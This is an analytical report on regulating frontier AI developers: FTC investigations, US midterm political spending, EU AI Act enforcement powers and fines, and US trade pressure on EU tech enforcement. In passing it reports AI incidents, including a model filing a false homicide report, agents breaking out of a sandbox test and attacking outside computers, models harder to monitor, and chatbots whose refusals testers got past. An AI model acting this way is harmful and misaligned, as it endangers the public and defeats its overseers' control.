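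The evidence that the FTC singled out Anthropic is weak, however. OpenAI received the same kind of document demand, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Investigators also had a new reason to question Anthropic, which disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. An impartial agency might have taken every step the FTC has taken so far. The clearest sign of bias would be treating two companies differently for similar conduct, and the FTC has not yet made a decision that would allow that comparison.

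### What political spending tells a regulator

Companies can influence an enforcer without asking a politician for anything. In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) proposed that a company's political spending shows regulators how ready it is to fight them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a regulator gains 10 points by sanctioning a company that gives in and loses 5 if the company fights. If *f* is the probability of a fight, the regulator expects 10(1 − *f*) − 5*f* points, which is positive only when *f* is below two thirds. A company that can persuade the regulator that *f* is above two thirds will escape the sanction. Any company can easily threaten to fight, so the regulator has little reason to believe a threat alone. Large political spending is more convincing, because a company that never meant to fight would have less reason to pay for it.

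Gordon and Hafer drew two predictions from their formal model. Companies that spend heavily on politics should comply less and yet receive less monitoring, and companies with publicly visible problems should cut their political spending. They tested these predictions with Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection data on 63 privately operated nuclear plants and data on their parent companies' political spending. They found strong support for the first and more qualified support for the second.

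The result is striking because one would hope that nuclear safety inspections depended only on danger. But the companies chose how much to spend, and large spenders may differ from small ones in ways the data do not show. Nuclear plants have resident inspectors and detailed licences, which AI laboratories lack. An AI regulator depends more on what developers choose to reveal, so its reluctance to look closely could do more damage.

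### Money, jobs and public concern

Two networks of political funds together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and date from just after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
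| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 backed, 41 elected | 17 backed, 10 elected |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his bid for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. A legislator elsewhere could reasonably conclude that sponsoring an AI law attracts well-funded opposition.

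Political spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. His decision seems to fit Gordon and Hafer's second prediction, since OpenAI had a very public safety problem, but he was responding to his own staff rather than making a calculation about regulators.

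Anthropic's spending fits their theory poorly, because it supports stricter rules. But a company can want a strong statute and still fight a particular sanction. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the leaders of both companies called again for tighter rules on 30 November. These calls don't show how either company would respond to a fine.

AI companies' economic importance gives politicians another reason for caution. Anthropic's share sale could raise $100 billion or more and value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Once pension funds and small investors own the shares, a sanction that lowers the share price will also cost many voters money.

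Public concern pushes politicians towards stronger enforcement. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By election day, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

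### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, but how much AI contributed is unclear. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* stresses high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, but the question combined the two issues, and someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on safety tests.

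The new majority will struggle to change the statute. An early count gave Democrats 54 Senate seats with two races undecided, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump has also promised to use his veto, which only a two-thirds majority in each chamber can override.

Democrats will gain more from powers they can use alone. From January 2027 a Senate majority can reject the president's nominees to the FTC, and committee chairs can summon company executives and the officials who are supposed to supervise them. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

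Congress can also gather its own evidence. Its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. All four first refused to help plan a terrorist attack but then supplied usable material in less than 12 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026).

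Some of this pressure comes from both parties. On 3 December, while Republicans still controlled the Senate, its Banking Committee questioned the head of the chip maker Nvidia for more than three hours about chips diverted to China. It then voted to compel the commerce secretary, whose department enforces the export rules, to testify if he did not appear voluntarily. No senator audibly dissented, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

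Congress can use a hearing to embarrass an enforcer that does too little, but it cannot order the FTC to bring a case or stop the president from dismissing a commissioner who brings one. The midterms therefore made inaction riskier for the agency without protecting it if it acts.

### Should politicians control enforcers?

Chief Justice John Roberts made the democratic case for political control in Trump v. Slaughter, writing that officials like Slaughter "exercise the president's power, not their own" and must therefore answer to him. Voters can remove a president whose agencies enforce the law badly, but not a commissioner. Political control can also correct an agency that has grown too close to an industry. And an enforcer that wants political leaders to support it against a frontier developer should expect them to have some say in which cases it brings.

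Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). She argued that Congress may limit the grounds for removal. Her position also has a democratic basis, because elected legislators wrote those limits and an elected president signed them. Without those limits, a company needs to win over only the president to escape a sanction, and the president can also use the agency against a critic.

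Elections are a weak check on such favours. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and they may never learn that the White House had a case dropped. In 1980 they could see Congress restrict the FTC, because members voted in public on a law that applied to every children's advertiser. They could not judge a private instruction to spare or pursue one AI company unless it became public.

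## What can the European Union do to a frontier developer, and what has it done?

In the European Union, politicians decide directly whether to sanction a frontier developer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and its 27 commissioners also run the EU's trade and industrial policy. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to question a provider, test its models, order changes, take a model off the European market and fine the company. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to question providers.

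### The powers, article by article

| Article of the AI Act | What it allows | Who decides | Known use by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demanding documents and information | The Commission, acting through the AI Office | August and November |
| 92 | Evaluating a model | The AI Office, after consulting the member states; the Commission demands access and appoints outside experts | None announced |
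| 93 | Requiring corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model | The Commission | None announced |
| 101 | Fining the provider | The Commission | None announced |

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. For the most capable models, these documents include risk assessments and records of incidents. The AI Office may first invite the provider to a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation about the problem. Outsiders can also start an inquiry. A business that builds products on another company's model has the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, according to Mondaq. The AI Office has opened a separate channel for whistleblowers.

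Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It does not need the Board's consent. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate a model if the company's answers are insufficient to show whether it complies, or if systemic risks in the EU need investigating. In the second case, the Office does not have to wait for an unsatisfactory answer.

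The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

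A few months earlier, the Commission had depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman replied that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

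Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to obey the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

Withdrawing a model applies only to the European market, so it is of limited use against a dangerous experiment. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test, and a ban on selling a model in Europe would not stop its developer from testing it in California. The developer would lose its European revenue, however, so the threat of a ban might still make it test more carefully.

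The Commission can skip the milder steps if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then keep a model off the market by an interim decision, before it opens the proceedings that lead to a fine. This partly answers the objection that a regulator who starts with persuasion always lets a company commit one breach. But the Commission needs at least preliminary evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose provider appeared to have followed every rule.

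Article 94 gives model providers the same rights that EU product law gives other companies. These include the right to be told the grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to respond before it takes effect.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can fine a company regardless of where it is headquartered, but only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

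Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request or denies access to a model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaches the Act's main duties: 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. A company therefore cannot reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a breach, although the Commission may still set a lower fine for an evasive answer than for a dangerous release. Mondaq gives the correct maximum for refusing to cooperate, but Lawfare incorrectly gives 1 percent or €7.5 million.

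### Time limits and access to the file

Before it fines a provider, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. A draft from March guaranteed only 14 days, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

The company can see the Commission's file only after receiving these findings. Its staff can read the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company must name in advance, can see most of the rest without redactions. They may not pass on what they read, even to the company.

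The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If a provider broke the Act on 1 October 2026 and the Commission took no such step, the power to fine would expire on 1 October 2031. A request sent in September 2031 would extend it to September 2036. Time spent in the EU's courts does not count towards either limit.

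These periods protect the Commission from a company that tries to escape a fine by delaying until time runs out. They also remove any urgency, and a company that expects a fine in eight years will give it little weight.

The procedural rules for models have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Similar rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, were still in draft in October. They would cover the systems that the Commission itself has supervised since legislators amended the Act in the summer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

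The amendments gave the Commission wider powers over these systems than over models. It can inspect a company's premises, interview people there, and impose penalties that grow until the company complies. ChatGPT is a system OpenAI builds on its own models, so the Commission can send inspectors to OpenAI to investigate ChatGPT, but it has to rely on requests and evaluations for the underlying model.

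### Why the AI Office's place in the Commission matters

The AI Office is a department of the Commission. Its officials can investigate a company and recommend a sanction, but only the Commission as a whole can impose one. Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner responsible for technology, and Ursula von der Leyen is the Commission's president. If the AI Office were an independent agency like a data protection authority, its head could fine a company without asking either of them.

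An advantage of this arrangement is that every fine starts with some political backing, because the AI Office cannot fine anyone unless the Commission has agreed. The people who give that backing also control the EU's response if a foreign government retaliates. When an independent agency fines a powerful company, its government may disown the decision.

The Commission has to weigh a sanction against its other aims. It wants European companies to adopt AI faster and appointed a special envoy for industrial AI in June. It also wants a global agreement on AI that includes the United States, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A commissioner might delay a fine to help negotiate that agreement, or support the fine to show that Europe is serious.

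When a government overrules an independent regulator, the regulator can complain in public or resign. But if commissioners shelve a draft decision by the AI Office, the evidence may never become public. Parker's compliance trap would therefore be especially hard to detect in Brussels.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but this cannot be right because Virkkunen had already announced the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and dated them to that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn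 message she posted the following weekend.

Sources also disagree on whether companies had to answer. According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also called them simple requests. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so the provider has to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

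The requests were therefore binding, and "simple" meant that they were a mild first step. Euractiv explained that if a company did not reply, the Commission could send a second request, and that a company that ignored both would face a fine.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. They covered two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

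- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The other subject was copyright, on which the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Most of the 30 recipients seem to have been in this group, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier developers the Commission questioned about safety.

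The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in very close dialogue with them. By October it had confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen was probably describing the earlier requests in her Dublin speech, because the topics she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as in August, though some reports treated this as a new investigation of that summer's incidents.

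### The November questions

On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents. Virkkunen described them to four Portuguese journalists three days later. By then every company had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

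The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

The two companies had already reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall view of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her explanation that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

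In late July an official had been more reassuring, saying both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements can be true, because the official was speaking about the first incidents and Virkkunen about everything up to November. Together they suggest that companies tell the Commission about the large incidents they know will become public, and that it has incomplete knowledge of the rest.

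Asked what might come next, Virkkunen said the first steps are always requests for information, but the Commission could also open investigations. On 2 December, the AI Act's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent came into force. The same day, the Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta requests about such apps, but under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than double the maximum for a model provider that neglects a systemic risk.

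### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like the July break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that a sandbox test falls under this exemption.

The Commission can point to another part of the same law, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. The exemption would also help a company less if the model it was testing were already on sale.

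The companies slightly weakened the case for the exemption by reporting the incidents to the AI Office, because they treated them as something the Act might require them to report. But a careful lawyer would advise reporting anyway, so the reports are not an admission that the exemption doesn't apply.

OpenAI would probably also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the July break-in, because the break-in happened before Article 101 took effect. The Act's duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. A case about what the company did after 2 August, such as giving an incomplete answer or failing to improve its sandbox, would avoid this dispute.

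According to EUbusiness, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. This grace period matters less as developers replace those models.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. About half worked in the two teams closest to enforcement, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38). The campaign group SaferAI estimated that about 35 people actually work on enforcement.

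The AI Office had hardly grown as the start of its powers approached. Earlier in the year, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the two teams by about half if they all went there. Some will probably go elsewhere, because the office also became responsible for a large group of AI systems in the summer.

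The compliance team has 34 employees, and the August requests alone went to 30 companies. The team can send that many letters and read the replies, but checking them is harder, particularly when a reply runs to thousands of pages about a model that its developer has since replaced.

To help with evaluations, the Commission can keep a standing list of outside experts or directly appoint members of its scientific panel, a group of independent specialists. But it has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months. Developers are the main customers for this kind of testing, so the rule may count against some of the people who know most about it.

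### What signing the code of practice changes

The AI Act's duties for model providers are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign.

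A company that signs the code is still bound by the Act, but it can show that it complies by following the code. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in some other way, and the AI Office then has to assess whether their method is adequate. The AI Office also promised to work especially closely with signatories during the first year, before it could impose fines. When the Commission sets a fine, it has to take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

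All this gives signatories a gentler start. It may also soften the Act's duties, as Reed and colleagues found that official guidance does.

But signing the code also gives the Commission something specific to check, because signatories make detailed commitments about how they will assess risks and report incidents. If a signatory skips a step, the Commission can compare its conduct with the code instead of arguing over what a vague legal duty means. The Commission will probably find it easier to prove a breach by a careless signatory than by a company like Meta, which can defend its own interpretation of the Act. It may also find the signatory's breach easier to condemn, since the signatory agreed to the standard.

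### Constructive dialogue or early sanctions?

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers while it monitored the market. The law allows for a structured dialogue before a request for information, an evaluation or a corrective measure, and the enforcement pyramid also begins with dialogue.

The Commission can point to some results. Companies told it about serious incidents before the public knew, and it was able to leave some companies out of the August requests because they were already talking to it. The duties are new and technical, so an honest provider may misunderstand them. A failed first case would also weaken deterrence, particularly if the EU's courts ruled that the Act does not cover tests.

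In an open letter shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She added that it should not ignore biological risks simply because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

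Her estimate of three to six months is a judgement, not a research finding, but it fits the evidence from American paper mills on fines. The three-month point passed on 2 November, and the six-month point is 2 February 2027.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote a second letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the danger had grown sharply during the year, because the newest models could carry out serious cyberattacks and developers had lost control of AI systems that then attacked European computers. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own reports of, for example,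 how much computing power they used or how a model performed in tests, so the EU needs to be able to check those claims.

Virkkunen's admission that she had learned of some incidents from the press is the best evidence for the letters' position. The Commission had been talking to these companies for months and still did not know how many incidents there had been. But her explanation points to a remedy other than punishing concealment. If a company does not know what its agents did, the threat of a fine for incomplete reports cannot make it reveal the facts, but a separate penalty for inadequate monitoring might lead it to find them out.

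Besides dialogue and fines, the Commission could evaluate a model under Article 92. This would show companies that it is willing to escalate, and it would not require proof of a breach. The evaluation would also produce evidence that the Commission could use later and address the complaint in the second letter about unverified claims. The main obstacle is probably staffing, because evaluating a frontier model requires the same few specialists who are reading the replies.

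The first of the two letters went to the commissioners who would take the decisions, and the second went to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. These leaders cannot order the Commission to fine a company, but they choose the Commission's president together with the European Parliament, and their governments help decide the AI Office's budget. They can also tell the Commission whether they would support it if a sanction against an American company led to a conflict with the US government.

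## Has pressure from the United States changed how the EU punishes technology companies?

The Commission has already clashed several times with Washington over laws it has enforced for longer than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest digital platforms, known as gatekeepers, to treat rivals and business customers fairly, for example by not ranking their own services above competitors'. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires big online platforms to do more to combat illegal and harmful content and to be open about how they operate. The Commission also enforces the EU's much older competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position.

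Between April 2025 and July 2026 the Commission used these laws to impose six fines on four American companies.

| Company and conduct | Date | Law | Fine | Share of the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: kept app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers elsewhere | April 2025 | DMA | €500 million | 1.5% |
| Meta: made users accept personalised advertising or pay | April 2025 | DMA | €200 million | 1.4% |
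| Google: favoured its own advertising technology | September 2025 | Competition law | €2.95 billion | 10% |
| X: misled users with its "verified" badges, among other breaches | December 2025 | DSA | €120 million | Unknown |
| Google: favoured its own services in search results | July 2026 | DMA | €460 million | 1.3% |
| Google: restricted app developers in the same way as Apple | July 2026 | DMA | €430 million | 1.2% |

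The maximum fine under the DMA is 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to TechCentral.ie's *Apple, Meta hit with combined €700m in fines* (2025). The maximum is also 10 percent under competition law, and 6 percent under the DSA. The shares in the table use turnover in the year before each fine: about $391 billion for Apple, $165 billion for Meta, and $350 billion and then $403 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

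X does not publish its turnover. If it were $3 billion, the fine would be 78 percent of the maximum. If the Commission also counted the turnover of the other companies Elon Musk controls, the fine would be a far smaller share of the maximum.

### Apple and Meta, April 2025

The Commission opened DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google on 25 March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta thirteen months later, three weeks after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The White House called the fines economic extortion, while European critics thought they were too small. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, doubted in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) that the fines would change either company's behaviour.

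Apple rewrote its terms for app developers in June 2025, just before daily penalties could begin, and challenged its fine in court. In December the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026. The threat of further penalties may have done more than the fines to bring about these changes.

### Google's advertising technology, September 2025

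In July 2025 the EU accepted a trade deal that put a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Within weeks Trump threatened more tariffs over digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the EU must be prepared to walk away from the deal if he carried out his threats, according to The Irish Times' *Stand up to Trump on Big Tech, says EU antitrust chief* (2025).

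The Commission had planned to fine Google on 1 September. News reports based on unnamed officials said that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected because he feared it would endanger the deal. The Commission fined Google on 5 September. Reuters' *Europe forges ahead with Big Tech crackdown with X fine, defying Trump* (2025) called the amount "unexpectedly high". Trump threatened to respond under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president tax imports from countries whose trade practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

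In November 2025 Google offered to make its advertising tools easier for publishers and advertisers to use, but it would not sell part of the business to end its conflicts of interest, which was the remedy the Commission wanted most. Rupprecht Podszun, a competition law professor in Düsseldorf, told Reuters that the Commission's answer would be a "litmus test" of its new vigour. A campaign group was still calling for a sale in July 2026, so the Commission had apparently not ordered one by then.

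### X, December 2025

By the time the Commission fined X, after a two-year investigation, the US government had linked cuts in its steel tariffs to a weakening of the EU's digital rules and ordered its diplomats to lobby against those rules. TikTok, whose owner is Chinese, had faced a similar complaint about its public record of advertisements. It settled without a fine on the day the Commission fined X.

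The US response was severe for a fine of this size. Later that month the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against European companies, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The companies named included Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of AI models. The State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. Ifri's *Trump II and Digital Governance* (2026), a study from a French foreign policy institute, lists entry bans, tariff threats, export controls and social media campaigns as ways the administration tried to undermine European rules.

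It is unclear whether X has since done everything the Commission asked.

### Google again, July 2026

The second Google decision took 28 months, although the DMA's target is 12. In the meantime, the US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's largest tariffs, and his administration was rebuilding them under Section 301. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he had possible Section 301 actions against digital trade barriers "in draft" (Hubacker, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*, 2026). He also said his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (quoted in ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026).

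The Commission announced the fines on 23 July. The next day Trump wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price", that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", and that a trade investigation and a substantial tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

Four months later, the United States does not seem to have formally opened that investigation. A Townhall opinion piece of 28 November, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), still urged Trump to open it. Greer's office proposed a tariff of up to 15 percent on EU goods on 25 November, but the reason it gave was excess manufacturing capacity. The rate also matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, which the Commission expects the United States to respect, according to Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten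 zurück*.

The threat remains, though. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the proposal includes an alternative tariff rate of 20 percent for the EU, which the United States could impose if it decides that consultations or existing commitments are unsatisfactory. It could use that rate to punish the EU for a digital fine without mentioning digital rules.

Google had begun to comply before the decision. It was testing new ways to display shopping, hotel and flight results, which the European Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance" in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Google had also introduced new fees and terms for app developers on 30 June. The Commission gave Google 60 days, until about 21 September, to fix the rest. It is unclear whether Google met that deadline.

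### Did the threats delay or shrink the fines?

If American pressure worked, EU sanctions should come later or be smaller when trade disputes are tense. The best evidence for this is the timing of the July 2026 fines. The Commission opened its investigations into Google, Apple and Meta on the same day, but took fifteen months longer over Google than over the other two.

There are innocent explanations. Ribera called the Google cases complicated, and a search page that covers hotels, flights, shopping and sport is harder to redesign than a single set of terms for app developers. Regulators also reportedly gave Google extra time to propose solutions. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes earlier reports that the Commission had delayed the decision for fear of Trump's reaction, and a senior official's denial that the timing was related to tariffs.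 Both the reports and the denial relied on unnamed sources, so the denial deserves no more weight than the reports.

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that tariff threats had influenced the Commission's handling of American cases for the previous 18 months and had exposed divisions over how firmly to apply the rules. *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of the report, cites an unnamed official who said Brussels avoids needless provocation over technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied on the record that geopolitical pressure stops the Commission from opening investigations of American companies. His denial covers only the opening of investigations, and the Commission could still delay decisions or choose smaller fines.

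The size of the fines is weaker evidence than their timing. All four DMA fines were between 1.2 and 1.5 percent of the maximum. If growing pressure had reduced the fines, Google's should have been a smaller share of the maximum than Apple's and Meta's, but they were only slightly smaller. However, Trump was already using tariffs against Europe in April 2025, so pressure may have kept all four low. The Commission had imposed no DMA fines before he returned to office, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

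### Did the Commission go ahead regardless?

In much of the public record, the Commission kept imposing fines and opening cases whatever was happening in the trade talks, as it would if it were ignoring the threats. It imposed its largest fine less than two months after the trade deal, despite the trade commissioner's reported objection. It fined X while Washington was offering relief on steel, and it fined Google on the day the White House announced tariffs on more than 60 countries. In December 2025 it also began a competition investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI services out of WhatsApp.

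Daniel Mandrescu, a competition lawyer who teaches at Leiden University, thought the investigation showed that the threats were "rapidly losing" their strength. Ribera said that competition law should never be "a bargaining chip in trade negotiations".

These decisions are on the public record, while most of the evidence that pressure worked comes from anonymous sources. Still, the EU's willingness to act does not explain why one case took so long or why most of the fines were small. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, predicted that the EU would not repeal its technology laws to please Trump, but that the United States might be able to influence how the EU enforced them. So far, events have fit that prediction fairly well.

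### Were the fines small because the Commission wanted compliance?

The Commission has its own explanation. Ribera called the July decisions "decisive yet balanced", and the announcement gave as much attention to Google's improvements as to its breaches. A regulator that wants compliance more than punishment would be lenient with companies that settle or start to change, and become harsher with those that hold out. The treatment of TikTok, which settled and paid nothing, and X, which did not settle and paid €120 million, fits this pattern.

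The Commission also doesn't have to rely on the fine, because the DMA lets it impose periodic penalties on a company that misses its deadline. These can reach 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). For Alphabet that is about $55 million a day, so after 19 days the penalties could exceed both July fines combined. Under the enforcement pyramid, a modest fine is reasonable when a much heavier sanction can follow.

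Google's history counts against this explanation. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Nine years later it fined Google less than a fifth as much for similar conduct across several services, although it said it had taken repetition into account. The second fine was smaller partly because the DMA's duties had applied to Google only since March 2024, while the earlier breach had lasted for years. But a company that is fined less for reoffending has little reason to fear the next step. Johannes Reck, who runs the travel booking company GetYourGuide, told Kirkwood that a fine alone would not change Google's practices and asked for "recurring fines that make compliance the better deal".

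European politicians have sometimes made it harder for the Commission to persuade Washington that the EU only wants compliance. Fines reduce what member states have to contribute to the EU budget, and Townhall quotes France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, as calling a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream".

A regulator might impose a modest fine because it fears retaliation or because it prefers cooperation. If the company then refused to comply, a regulator that wanted compliance would start charging daily penalties, or order the sale of Google's advertising business if nothing milder worked, whereas a frightened one would keep finding reasons for more dialogue. The Commission's decisions in those two Google cases will therefore be better evidence of its motives than the size of the fines.

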